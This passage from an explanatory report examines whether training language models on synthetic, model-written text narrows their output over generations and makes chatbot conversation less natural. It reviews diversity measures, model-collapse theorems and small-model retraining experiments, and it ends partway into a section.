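# Does training on synthetic data make language models converse less naturally over successive generations?

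## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have become much better at mathematics and code. Many users find them no better at conversation, and some find them worse, as in a post on OpenAI's user forum titled *The model is getting better technically, but worse experientially*.

A growing part of the text that language models learn from is synthetic data, meaning text that a model wrote. A popular explanation for less natural conversation is that the language gets a little poorer each time a new model learns partly from the output of older ones. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write that common patterns take up more and more of the data, rare and complex ones fade, and the output comes to look "increasingly templated and less natural". Model collapse is the usual name for this loss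 of fidelity to human writing, though authors define it differently.

The explanation is really a chain of three claims:

1. Recursive training narrows language. Recursive training means training a series of models in which each learns from the output of its predecessors. One round of the series is a generation.
2. Developers train frontier models, the most capable ones available, in a way that sets off this narrowing.
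3. The narrowing is what users notice when they complain about the conversation.

Evidence for one link does not establish the next. In a laboratory, a small model may lose half its vocabulary after a few rounds of training on only its own output, while a company that mixes in plenty of human text may never see the effect. A released model may also have a narrow style for reasons unrelated to synthetic data. This report therefore uses "distribution narrowing" to mean any fall in the variety of a model's output, whatever the cause. The tail of the distribution is most at risk. It consists of the rare words, constructions and opinions that are each improbable but together make up a large share of human writing. According to Xie and Hu, each round of recursive training starts from a slightly thinner tail than the round before.

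### The stages of training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training changes those probabilities. To write, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text and acquires most of its general abilities at this stage, according to *Controllable AI* (2026). The resulting base model is fluent and knowledgeable but not yet an assistant. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

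Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model example answers, and it learns to imitate them. This stage adds little raw ability and mostly shapes how the model responds.

Preference training targets qualities such as tone, politeness and creativity, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) says are hard to pin down in a single correct response. People compare pairs of answers, developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict which answer people will prefer, and reinforcement learning then raises the probability of answers with high predicted scores. Direct preference optimization, a variant that takes less compute, skips the reward model and learns directly from the pairs. The judge can also be a model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published post-training recipe, for instance, takes its scores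 from a reward model that anyone can download.

Verifiable-reward training replaces the judge with a program that checks the answer. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the advantage of this method. Every prompt in its training set had an unambiguous automatic check, so the developers never had to rely on a noisy reward model. Raschka (2025), in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, traces the method's boom to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model showed in January 2025 that the method could produce reasoning. Nearly every major developer then released its own reasoning model.

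A real training run can contain all of this. The contents list of *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model, includes pretraining, two further stages on the base model, supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. But *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on post-training, notes that work on reasoning and agents often skips preference training. This matters for conversation because a program that checks a sum gives the same reward whether the explanation around it reads well or badly.

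In both kinds of reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own attempts, so in a loose sense all modern post-training feeds a model its own output. But a reward decides which attempts count, and it adds outside information, from human taste or a proof checker, that plain imitation of a predecessor does not. Reinforcement learning can still narrow a model's language, because it raises the probability of some answers at the expense of others. This narrowing can happen in a single model, without a series of predecessors, so reinforcement learning is a rival explanation to recursive training on synthetic data.

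### Four routes for model-written text

Most people think of synthetic data as entering training through the crawled web. Developers take much of their pretraining text from the internet, where people now publish a great deal that models wrote or helped to write. Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, argued that later models would inevitably learn from a mix of human and model-written text, since readers can hardly tell the two apart. Developers don't choose this synthetic material, which comes from many different models in unknown amounts.

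Developers also add synthetic text to pretraining data on purpose, having a model rephrase existing documents or write new ones because good human text is limited. According to Raschka, developers generally turned to synthetic data for pretraining in 2024, when all the major laboratories began making their data mixtures more elaborate.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, often a small "student" on a large "teacher". It can pass conversational habits directly from one to the other. Guo, Shang and colleagues describe a project in which researchers had ChatGPT converse with itself, then used the transcripts to improve a different model, LLaMA. Distillation becomes recursive training only when students go on to act as teachers. Xie and Hu distinguish a single round of distillation from recursive training because model collapse unfolds over many rounds.

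Finally, a developer can use a model's own outputs to post-train its successor. An early example is the self-instruct method, which starts from a small set of human-written instructions, has the model write many more, and trains on the result. Of the four routes, this is the closest to the closed loop in the theory, although a developer can filter the text or keep only the answers that pass a check before training on it.

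Chatbots learn their conversational style largely in post-training, and most web text is not dialogue. If synthetic text does affect how models converse, distillation and the reuse of model outputs therefore seem more likely causes than synthetic text on the web, which is the focus of public discussion.

### What counts as natural conversation

Conversational naturalness is how closely a model's turns in a dialogue resemble what a competent human partner would say, in wording, length, rhythm and response to context. The core of this definition is old. *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021), a survey of the criteria researchers had used, found that "naturalness" and "humanness" both meant how plausibly a person could have given the response.

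Naturalness is different from correctness. For *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) hired professional script writers to write dialogues, then had models supply the next turn. In one dialogue, a customer is choosing a vehicle. The script writer's assistant mentions a popular truck and asks whether the customer has taken one for a test drive. A model produced a numbered list of at least six questions about towing, passengers, fuel and budget. Nothing in the list is wrong, and a salesperson might want all of the answers, but an annotator marked it as a different style and not a reasonable continuation. In *VIBE-Bench*, Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2026) score naturalness separately from helpfulness. They tell raters not to give high marks for correct grammar alone and to mark down replies that read like checklists or encyclopedia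 entries.

Readability is separate too. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) examined constructions known to slow human readers down, such as stacked nouns and verbs made from nouns. All nine of the frontier and near-frontier models they tested used more rare word sequences than human writers did. Such prose is tiring but not narrow in the sense of the recursive explanation, which predicts text that is too ordinary. A bland reply can also be easy to read.

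The distinction that causes the most trouble is between judging one reply and judging many. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 replies, 604 compared time to a river. Any one of these replies would seem normal, since plenty of human writers would have said the same, and the oddity is visible only across the whole set. (Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so the figure is an extreme.) Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, define naturalness separately for the two cases. For a single text, the test is "could it have been produced by a native speaker?" For a model, the test is whether a group of native speakers could have produced the whole set of its texts, so a model can pass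 the first test on every reply and still fail the second.

So a narrower range of replies across users does not necessarily explain what one user feels. It could if someone who talks to the same model every day sees enough of its replies to be irritated when the twentieth one opens the same way. This link to the third claim is plausible, but it needs its own evidence.

A model's default style can also differ from what it is able to do. In the Turing test, an interrogator chats with a person and a machine and tries to identify the person. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) report in *Who are you?* that GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, passed as the human in 73% of games when researchers told it to adopt a particular persona. In the original study, Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), the same systems did not pass reliably without the persona instructions. A paragraph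 of instructions could hardly have restored an ability that training had removed, so at least some of GPT-4.5's stiffness probably came from its default style. The result does not settle the question for later models.

### The measures and their blind spots

Perplexity expresses how surprised a language model is by a text. For a text of $N$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$ it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

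where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to each token before seeing it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens.

Researchers use perplexity in two ways. They can test the model under study on human text, where rising perplexity means that the model fits human writing less well. They can also have an independent model score the text that the studied model produces, where falling perplexity means that the text has become more predictable. Recursive narrowing should produce both changes at once. Neither result measures quality. Guo, Shang and colleagues note that coherent writing can have high perplexity just because it is inventive. An ordinary perplexity also does not show that a reply suited the person who received it.

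Distinct-n is the share of word sequences of length $n$ that are different from one another: the number of unique sequences divided by the total. Its inventors wanted to catch chatbots that answered "I don't know" to everything. Take two invented replies and ignore capitals and punctuation:

- That sounds hard. Want to talk?
- That sounds fun. Want to talk?

Each reply has six words and so five pairs of neighbouring words. All five pairs within a reply are different, so each reply has a distinct-2 of 5/5, or 1.0, the highest possible score. The two replies together have ten pairs, but "that sounds", "want to" and "to talk" each occur twice, so only seven pairs are different and distinct-2 falls to 0.7. (Some researchers join the texts end to end first, as in *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022). That adds the pair "talk that" where the replies meet and gives 8/11, or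 about 0.73.) A hundred copies of the first reply, counted together without joining them, would score 5/500, or 0.01, although each copy on its own would still score 1.0.

The score also falls as texts get longer, because words start to recur, so comparisons need samples of equal length. A more serious problem is that it doesn't measure whether a reply fits the conversation. If the first reply went to someone who had lost a job and the second to someone on the way to a festival, swapping them would ruin both conversations but leave distinct-2 at 0.7.

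Self-BLEU measures repetition by comparing a model's outputs with one another. It is based on BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts how many word sequences a text shares with a set of reference texts. Researchers score each output against all the others and take the average, so a high value means that the outputs are similar. Like distinct-n, self-BLEU measures only surface wording, so ten paraphrases of one piece of advice can score as varied.

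Sentence embeddings are meant to fix that. An embedding model turns each sentence into a list of numbers that represents a point in space, with sentences of similar meaning close together. The average distance between all pairs of points is a rough measure of semantic variety. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 ways of computing diversity from embeddings and found that this average, the most common choice, did worse than several alternatives.

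Schaeffer and colleagues show how similarity scores can mislead. An earlier paper, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), argued that different models give nearly the same answers to open-ended questions, and it treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. But when Schaeffer and colleagues paired replies that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded that threshold. Sharing a topic and format is enough to make two texts score as more similar. The original paper's pairs exceeded the threshold two to three times as often, so some sameness remains, but less than the raw figure suggests. The problem is acute in dialogue, because a good reply should stay on the other person's topic.

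All four of these measures treat texts as an unordered collection, so they miss the structure of conversation. For instance, people who talk to each other start to use similar wording. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) finds the same convergence between people and ChatGPT, with the model adapting more than the user. To detect this convergence, a researcher has to compare each turn with the one before.

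Human ratings, the remaining option, come closest to measuring naturalness but are noisy. In the study with script writers, five annotators compared each model's turn with the human one for content, style and reasonableness. All five agreed on only about a quarter of the items, and average agreement was 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Automatic scores were a poor substitute, since the best single measure of style had a correlation of only 0.41 with the human ratings, and language models acting as judges reached only 0.15 to 0.35.

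What raters are asked to judge also matters. Much of the available data records which of two answers people preferred, which may not be the more natural one. In *HumT DumT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) measured human-like tone by how much more probable a text was after "he said" or "she said" than after "it said". Across more than 400,000 examples, users tended to prefer the less human-like answer. Some told the researchers that phrases like "happy to help" just made replies longer. Human-like tone is only one part of naturalness, and a competent human partner might drop such phrases too. Still, a model can rank higher on preference while its conversation becomes less like a person's.

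## What the mathematics says about models trained on their own output

The first of the three claims has the firmest support, because it is a theorem that recursive training narrows the output of simple models. The best-known account, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), found that indiscriminate training on model output makes the tails of the original distribution disappear. But the theorems rest on assumptions, and changing just one can replace certain collapse with a small error that stops growing.

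### A model that only counts

If "happy to help" makes up 12 of the 1,000 phrases in a training sample, a model that learns only how often each phrase occurs gives it a probability of 0.012. The next generation learns the same way, by counting phrases in a sample of $n$ phrases drawn from that model.

A phrase of probability $p$ fails to appear in a single draw with probability $1-p$, so it is missing from the whole sample with probability

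$$(1-p)^n$$

For $p = 0.001$ and $n = 1{,}000$ this is about 0.37, so a phrase expected to appear once on average is missing from more than a third of samples. When it is missing, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and no later model can produce it unless the phrase is reintroduced by outside text or by smoothing, a correction that reserves a little probability for phrases absent from the sample.

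Overall variety shrinks too. Let $D$ be the chance that two phrases drawn at random from the model are different:

$$D = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

If phrase $i$ turns up $X_i$ times in the sample, its new probability is $X_i/n$. The usual formula for the variance of a count gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{X_i}{n}\right)^2\right] = p_i^2 + \frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{n}$$

The terms $p_i(1-p_i)$ add up to exactly $D$ over all phrases. So the sum of squares rises by $D/n$ on average, and

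$$\mathbb{E}[D_{\text{new}}] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)D$$

After $m$ generations, the expected diversity is $(1-1/n)^m$ times its initial value, where $n$ is the sample size. With samples of 1,000, it halves in about 693 generations.

An average measure of variety such as $D$ can stay almost flat while most rare phrases disappear, so its slow decline is consistent with the 37% chance of losing a rare phrase in a single round. Suppose a language has 1,000 equally common phrases. After five generations with samples of 1,000, only about 270 survive, while $D$ falls from 0.999 to 0.994.

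Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, proved the diversity formula for a small language model. For a given context (the tokens so far), they fit the probability of each possible next token by the same criterion that real language models use. Because their model shares nothing between contexts, the best fit is each token's share of the examples for that context. If each generation trains only on the previous generation's output, the model always ends with a single possible next token, which they call total collapse. For a context with $n$ examples, their bounds put the expected time to total collapse between the order of $n$ and the order of $n^2$ generations, and their simulations suggest that it is close to $n$. A context may have few examples even in a huge dataset.

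They also proved that the chance of a token being the sole survivor equals its original probability. In the counting model, a phrase's expected probability never changes from one round to the next, whereas in the popular picture each round favours what is already common. The actual probabilities drift up and down at random, and some reach zero and stay there.

Sampling error alone makes separate chains of models drift in different directions. If a tenth of people would compare time to a river, about a tenth of such chains would end up using only that comparison. When 15 models from different developers mostly settle on the river metaphor, sampling error is a poor explanation unless people favour the metaphor almost as heavily. Something must push the models the same way, such as shared training data or preferences.

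### The same loss in a bell curve

The argument for phrases also works for continuous quantities, such as the length of a reply. Suppose lengths follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. We draw $n$ lengths, then use their mean and their average squared distance from that mean as the mean and variance of the next bell curve.

The sample's own mean always sits a little closer to the sample than the true mean does, so the estimated variance comes out slightly low:

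$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2_{\text{new}}] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma^2$$

This is the same factor as before. The mean also shifts randomly in each generation, with an expected squared step of $\sigma^2/n$. The steps get smaller as the curve narrows, and over infinitely many generations their expected squares add up to the original variance. A model late in the chain therefore produces replies of nearly equal length. Across repeated runs of the chain, that length has nearly the same mean and variance as a single random draw from the first curve.

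Statisticians can correct the low estimate by dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$, which keeps the expected variance constant. Even so, the variance of almost every chain shrinks towards zero. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a factor of 0.5 followed by one of 1.5 leaves only 0.75 of the original variance. The average across chains stays constant only because a few have enormous variance. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, proved that almost every chain collapses this way in Gaussian fitting, unless the amount of data grows fast enough or old data stay in the training set.

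In the counting model, whether the sample grows "fast enough" depends on the product of the factors $(1-1/n)$, where $n$ is the sample size in each round. This product is the share of diversity that survives. If the sample doubles each round, starting from 1,000, the chain keeps about 99.8% of its diversity forever without any new human text. Adding 1,000 draws each round is too slow, and diversity eventually falls to zero. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats this as a practical question, since larger synthetic datasets require more computing power.

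### Three sources of error

All the losses described so far come from finite samples. Xie and Hu list two other sources of loss that Shumailov and colleagues identified, and more data from the same model fixes neither.

One source of error is a model's limited capacity, or "functional expressivity error". For example, human replies to a casual question might be either one word or several sentences long, with little in between. A model that can only represent lengths as a bell curve has a single peak, which may fall at a length hardly anyone uses. A second bell curve can copy the first perfectly, so in this example the error is introduced only once. It can happen again if later models have a different or smaller capacity.

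The other is imperfect learning, or "functional approximation error". The model may be capable of a good fit that training doesn't find, for instance because training stops early or favours simple patterns. Since a developer is likely to use similar procedures each time, this error may be in the same direction in every generation, and could then add up much faster than random drift.

The theorem about total collapse covers only sampling error, as Seddik and colleagues acknowledge, because their models are unbiased and would recover the original distribution exactly from infinite data. Real networks also smooth the distribution by giving some probability to phrases absent from their training data, so a lost phrase can come back. How often it does depends on how the network generalises, not on how often people say it.

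### Keeping the human data

In the derivations above, each new dataset replaces the last. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, thought this unrealistic, because old text stays on the web as new text is added. They compared the two cases in linear regression, where a model predicts a number from $d$ inputs by giving each input a weight.

A true rule with random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ produces the first $T$ examples, which stand in for human data. The first model estimates the weights from them. It then relabels the same inputs with its own predictions plus fresh noise, the next model learns from those labels, and so on. The test error is the average squared gap between a model's predictions and the true rule. If each dataset replaces the last, the error at generation $g$ is

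$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times g$$

and if every dataset stays in the pool it is

$$E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\sum_{i=1}^{g}\frac{1}{i^2} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

When each new batch of synthetic data replaces the previous one, every round adds the full amount of new noise to the old. When the batches accumulate, the $i$-th batch is only $1/i$ of the pool when it arrives, so its noise shifts the weights by $1/i$ as much and adds $1/i^2$ as much squared error. The $1/i^2$ terms sum to less than $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.645, however many rounds there are.

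Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered a chain that discards old data but increases the size of each synthetic dataset in proportion to the generation number. The table gives the error in each case as a multiple of the first model's error. The last column uses the same formula but assumes that every new batch is human-written.

| Generation | Replace, same size | Replace, growing size | Accumulate | All new data human |
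|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 | 0.01 |
| Eventually | no limit | no limit | 1.645 | 0 |

By generation 100, only 1% of the accumulated data is human, yet the error is less than 1.65 times the first model's. According to *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Dey and Donoho's *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this bound to exponential families, a broad class of statistical models that includes the bell curve and the phrase counter.

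The bound holds only if the original data stay in the pool permanently, the model can represent the true rule, and each model's labels are its unaltered predictions plus noise, with no systematic bias. A base model sampled without adjustment comes fairly close to meeting the last condition, but a chatbot trained to write in a particular style does not, and much of the synthetic text on the web comes from chatbots.

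A model can also lose rare features of its training data while its average error stays bounded. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained successive image models on an accumulating set of face pictures, the later models still varied in major features such as gender but seemed to have stopped producing glasses and accessories. However, the error rose slowly in that experiment, unlike in their language experiments.

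Seddik and colleagues also studied a different mixture for the phrase counter, in which each generation trains on the original human sample plus fresh output from only the latest model. Total collapse no longer occurs on average. With a large human sample, diversity stays close to the original even if synthetic examples far outnumber human ones. But their guarantee that the individual probabilities also stay close to the first model's requires synthetic data to be exponentially scarcer than human data. That condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. Still, it illustrates that a model can remain varied while drifting from the particular mix of things people say.

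### Missing tails and fixed mismatches

Two papers that share some authors reach more pessimistic conclusions because they assume the synthetic data contains errors that more data cannot average out.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, build on the fact that word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law. The item of rank $i$ has a probability proportional to $i^{-\beta}$, so a few items are very common and many are rare. They assume that model output contains only the $k$ most common items. This can happen because the generation settings exclude unlikely tokens, or because the model learned from a finite sample. A sample of $T_0$ items covers only ranks up to roughly $T_0^{1/\beta}$.

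The next model in their simplest theorem is a lookup table that answers correctly only if the item was in its training data. Up to constant factors, its error on human data after $T$ synthetic examples is

$$E \approx T^{-(\beta-1)/\beta} + k^{-(\beta-1)}$$

More data shrinks the first term but does not change the second. If $\beta = 1.5$ and the cutoff is at rank 10,000, items beyond the cutoff make up about 0.8% of human text, and no amount of synthetic text will teach the model any of them. The model largely stops improving after roughly a million examples. If each generation learns only from the one before, the second term grows in proportion to the number of generations, much like the replacement case in the regression.

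Mixing in human data makes the stall temporary. If a share $\pi$ of the examples is human, the stall lasts for about $1/\pi$ times the number of examples it took to reach it. The error then falls again as if the model had trained on the human examples alone. In the case above, with 1% human text, the model would need about a hundred million examples before it began to pick up the missing items. According to the paper, the effect is weaker when an item has no single right answer. This is common in conversation, so the clean stall and recovery are unlikely to carry over unchanged.

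Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, return to linear regression, but with no chain of generations. They train one model on a mixture of real examples and synthetic ones whose underlying rule differs from the true rule by a fixed amount $c^2$. If $p_2$ is the synthetic share and $N$ the total number of examples, then for large $N$

$$E \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{N} + p_2^2c^2$$

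The second term is a floor on the error, which eventually stops improving unless the synthetic share goes to zero. The paper calls this strong model collapse and warns that it can happen with as little as 1% synthetic data. Weighting real and synthetic data differently doesn't solve it, because the best weight on the synthetic data tends to zero as the dataset grows.

The height of the floor depends on the share of synthetic data. The well-known 1% share has a permanent but tiny effect, since the floor is one ten-thousandth of $c^2$. If the noise variance and the mismatch both equal 1, the floor becomes noticeable only once there are about 10,000 examples for each input. At a 50% share, it is a quarter of $c^2$, which is serious.

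One of the two papers on linear regression finds that collapse is avoidable, and the other finds that even a trace of synthetic data causes it. Much of the apparent conflict comes from their different assumptions about the synthetic labels. Gerstgrasser and colleagues generate these labels with a model trained on the real data, so the mismatch between synthetic and real labels is a sampling error that would shrink with a larger first sample. *Strong Model Collapse* holds the mismatch fixed while the dataset grows without limit. A fixed mismatch seems to describe chatbot text better, because chatbots' habits don't fade as they write more.

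The rest of the conflict is over the definition of "model collapse". Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the term for error that grows without limit, while *Strong Model Collapse* uses it for cases where more data no longer helps. The accumulating chain in the table collapses only in the second sense. At generation 100 it has a hundred times as much data as the first model but a somewhat higher error, whereas the same amount of human data would have cut the error to a hundredth. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count at least four phenomena called model collapse, including shrinkage to one or a few outputs and the reverse, a drift towards uniform randomness.

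### Choosing which outputs to keep

In practice, developers and users publish the replies they like and discard the rest, and the software that picks tokens also introduces bias. The text they pass on is therefore not a random sample of what a model writes.

A low temperature setting can make a model's output less varied over generations, even without sampling error. Temperature controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens, and as Xie and Hu explain, a setting below 1 reduces randomness. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose two replies start at 60% and 40%, and each generation learns perfectly from an unlimited supply of text written by the previous one at this setting. The more common reply rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%, and after four generations it is above 99.8%. *Heat Death of Generative Models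 in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024) proves more generally that low temperature leads to a single dominant output from almost any starting point. According to the paper, its results still hold if a limited amount of outside data is added in each round.

Human choice has a similar effect, except that it favours what the curators like over what is already common. Ferbach and colleagues studied loops of this kind in 2024, in which the output climbs towards the curators' preferences while variety falls. The phrase counter shows why the two go together. Give each phrase a weight $w_i$ for how readily a curator keeps it. After one round of selection its probability is

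$$p_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{p_i w_i}{\bar w}, \qquad \bar w = \sum_j p_j w_j$$

and a line of algebra gives the new average weight:

$$\bar w_{\text{new}} = \bar w + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(w)}{\bar w}$$

The average output keeps improving by the curator's standard until the curator likes all the remaining replies equally. Suppose ten replies are equally common at first, and the curator is twice as likely to keep one of them as each of the others. That reply makes up 78% of the output after five generations and 99% after ten.

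Human text now helps more when its share is larger. If half of every training set is fresh human text, in which the ten replies are still equally common, the favourite reply settles at 25%. It settles at 82% if a tenth of the set is human text, and at 98% if a hundredth is.

Whether such a loop harms conversation depends on what the curators prefer. If they favor natural dialogue, they would filter out stilted replies, and the typical reply could become more natural as the range of replies narrowed. Curators who reward thoroughness would get longer checklists. Preference training applies this kind of selection within the training of a single model.

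Verification filters a model's output by correctness instead of taste. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are correct, and a checker accepts 90% of the correct ones but also 30% of the wrong ones. Of the accepted answers, 87.5% are then correct. A fallible checker can therefore improve the data, as long as it accepts a larger share of the correct answers than of the wrong ones. Feng and colleagues, among others, analysed such filtering in 2024, though *Strong Model Collapse* noted at the time that there was still no rigorous study of its effectiveness.

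Filtering a model's answers for correctness can change their style, even though the check doesn't measure style. Suppose half of a model's answers follow a rigid template and half are loosely worded, and that the templated ones pass 90% of the time and the loose ones 60%. If each generation is trained on the answers that pass, the ratio of templated to loose answers grows by half every generation, and after five generations 88% of the answers follow the template. These figures are hypothetical, but training for mathematics and code could make a model sound more mechanical in this way if template-like answers really do pass more often.

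### One human example per round

News reports in mid-2026 were much more optimistic. Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* reported that adding a single human-made data point to the training data can prevent model collapse, even if a model wrote everything else. King's College London (2026), in *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'*, announced that one data point from the outside world prevents collapse "in all cases".

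The work behind these reports appeared in the journal *Physical Review Letters* in May 2026, and a preprint had been public since the previous year. Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, study exponential families. In each round the model trains on $M$ examples of its own output and $m$ examples from an outside distribution $q$, which could be human text. With no outside examples and ordinary fitting, the model collapses, for the same reason as the phrase counter. When outside data are present, the chain can instead settle into a stable pattern of fluctuation. For large $M$, the long-run probability of finding the model with parameters $\theta$ is

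$$P(\theta) = C\,p_0(\theta)^{2u}\,e^{-2m\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\theta)}$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how far the model's distribution is from $q$. The factor $p_0$ is a prior, a built-in weighting towards some parameter values, and $u$ is 1 if the modeller uses a prior and 0 if not. $C$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If a finite $C$ exists, the model doesn't collapse.

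Surprisingly, $M$ does not appear in the formula, so a single outside example per round can be enough even if the model's own output outnumbers it a million to one. In ordinary statistics, one example in a million has almost no effect. In a closed loop, however, the model's own examples carry no new information and only shift it at random, while the outside example shifts it in the same direction, on average, every round.

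Avoiding collapse is a low bar, however. For the phrase counter with $m$ fresh human phrases per round, the formula implies that the long-run diversity is

$$D = \frac{2m}{2m+1}\,D_{\text{human}}$$

With $m = 1$, the model keeps two-thirds of human diversity. For the earlier language of 1,000 equally common phrases, that makes it about as varied as a model that uses only three phrases equally often. To be as varied as a model that uses 500 phrases equally often, it would need about 500 fresh human phrases in every round.

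The announcement's "in all cases" is also stronger than the preprint's wording. Jangjoo and colleagues write that one data point "may be sufficient" and that the outcome depends on the model, the prior and the outside data. The phrase counter is an exception when the one outside phrase is the same in every round, because the chain then ends up with only that phrase. The theorem also requires an outside example in every round, though the headlines could give the impression that one is enough permanently.

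A prior can sometimes prevent collapse without any outside data. In an example from the paper that uses the Poisson distribution for counts, a chain with a prior still collapses to zero. Even when a prior does prevent collapse, the formula with $m = 0$ has no term that depends on human text. The chain settles around the prior and loses all trace of the human text it first learned from.

Jangjoo and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks have far more parameters than classical statistics assumes and operate in a very different regime. King's College London mentions similar evidence from restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network, and says the group hopes to test larger ones. In these equations, random drift takes on the order of $M$ generations, so a chain with a million synthetic examples per round would need roughly a million generations to approach its long-run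 state. Selection and low temperature can take effect within five or ten generations, and one example in a million offers practically no protection against them.

### Distance from a source is not naturalness

The theorems deal with different quantities: the chance that two phrases differ, the spread of a bell curve, the error of a prediction, and the share of items absent from a model's training data. Apart from the results on selection, they all concern how far a model has moved from a source distribution or how much variety it has lost. None of the theorems defines natural conversation.

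The theorems describe only how far a model moves from its source, which for pretraining is mostly web text. Post-training deliberately moves the model away from that text, so a model can become better to talk to as it gets further from its source.

These theorems also offer little insight into how models reply to a particular person. The model of Seddik and colleagues does condition on context, but it treats each context separately, and conversations rarely repeat word for word. With one example per context, $n$ is 1 and the factor $(1-1/n)$ is zero, so the model would collapse in the first round and repeat the only reply it had for that context. Large language models avoid this by applying what they learn from one context to similar ones, but none of these theorems describes how. This gap also appears in experiments. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) finds that one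 round of large-scale pretraining on synthetic text does not necessarily make a model worse at predicting held-out text, despite theoretical forecasts of harm.

Finally, the theorems measure a loss only by the probabilities of what is lost. If the probabilities are the same, losing a thousand rare misspellings counts as just as bad as losing a thousand rare ways of responding to someone whose father has just died.

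## Experiments that retrain small models on their own output

The theorems don't describe how a neural network generalises from one context to another, so several groups have tried recursive training on real networks. They use small models because every generation requires training a model and then generating text with it. Guo and colleagues' model had only 350 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), yet one six-generation chain for a single task took about 700 hours of graphics-processor time.

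### Church towers and jackrabbits

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, Meta's 125-million-parameter base model, on a collection of Wikipedia articles, which lowered the model's perplexity on held-out articles from 115 to 34. They divided the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model generate the next 64 tokens after each block, producing a synthetic dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on this dataset, used it to generate another, and continued this way for nine generations. They ran the whole process five times.

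When no original text was kept, the later models' perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. That would put it between 54 and 62, worse than the first model's but much better than that of OPT-125m before fine-tuning. In another set of runs, every generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance declined only slightly. These models made ten passes over their data instead of five, so the original text may not be the only reason they did better.

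Shumailov and colleagues also had the first model score text from later generations. Most of this text became more predictable over the generations, as the narrowing explanation predicts. But a growing number of passages were ones the first model would almost never have produced. In one example, the prompt is about medieval English church towers. The first model's continuation is a muddled paragraph about Revival architecture. The fifth generation's is a list of languages, from English to Kyrgyz. The ninth generation's describes a place with large populations of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. This text is monotonous in form and absurd in content, and people don't complain of anything like it in current chatbots.

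Repetition was an obvious possible cause of the decline, so the researchers reran the experiment with a penalty on repeated phrases. The penalty made the results worse. The models avoided repeats by choosing less likely continuations, their successors learned from those, and perplexity doubled compared with the original.

Shumailov and colleagues generated the models' text with beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step and returns the most probable one at the end. Like sampling at a low temperature, this produces too much of what was already likely. The experiment therefore shows that this training loop degrades a model, but it doesn't separate the effect of repeated retraining from the effect of beam search.

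### Measuring the language itself

The experiment by Guo and colleagues is the most relevant of the small ones because it measured variety in words, grammar and meaning, which is a more direct way to study language than perplexity. They started each of the six generations from a fresh copy of OPT-350M, a larger relative of OPT-125m, and trained it only on the previous generation's output.

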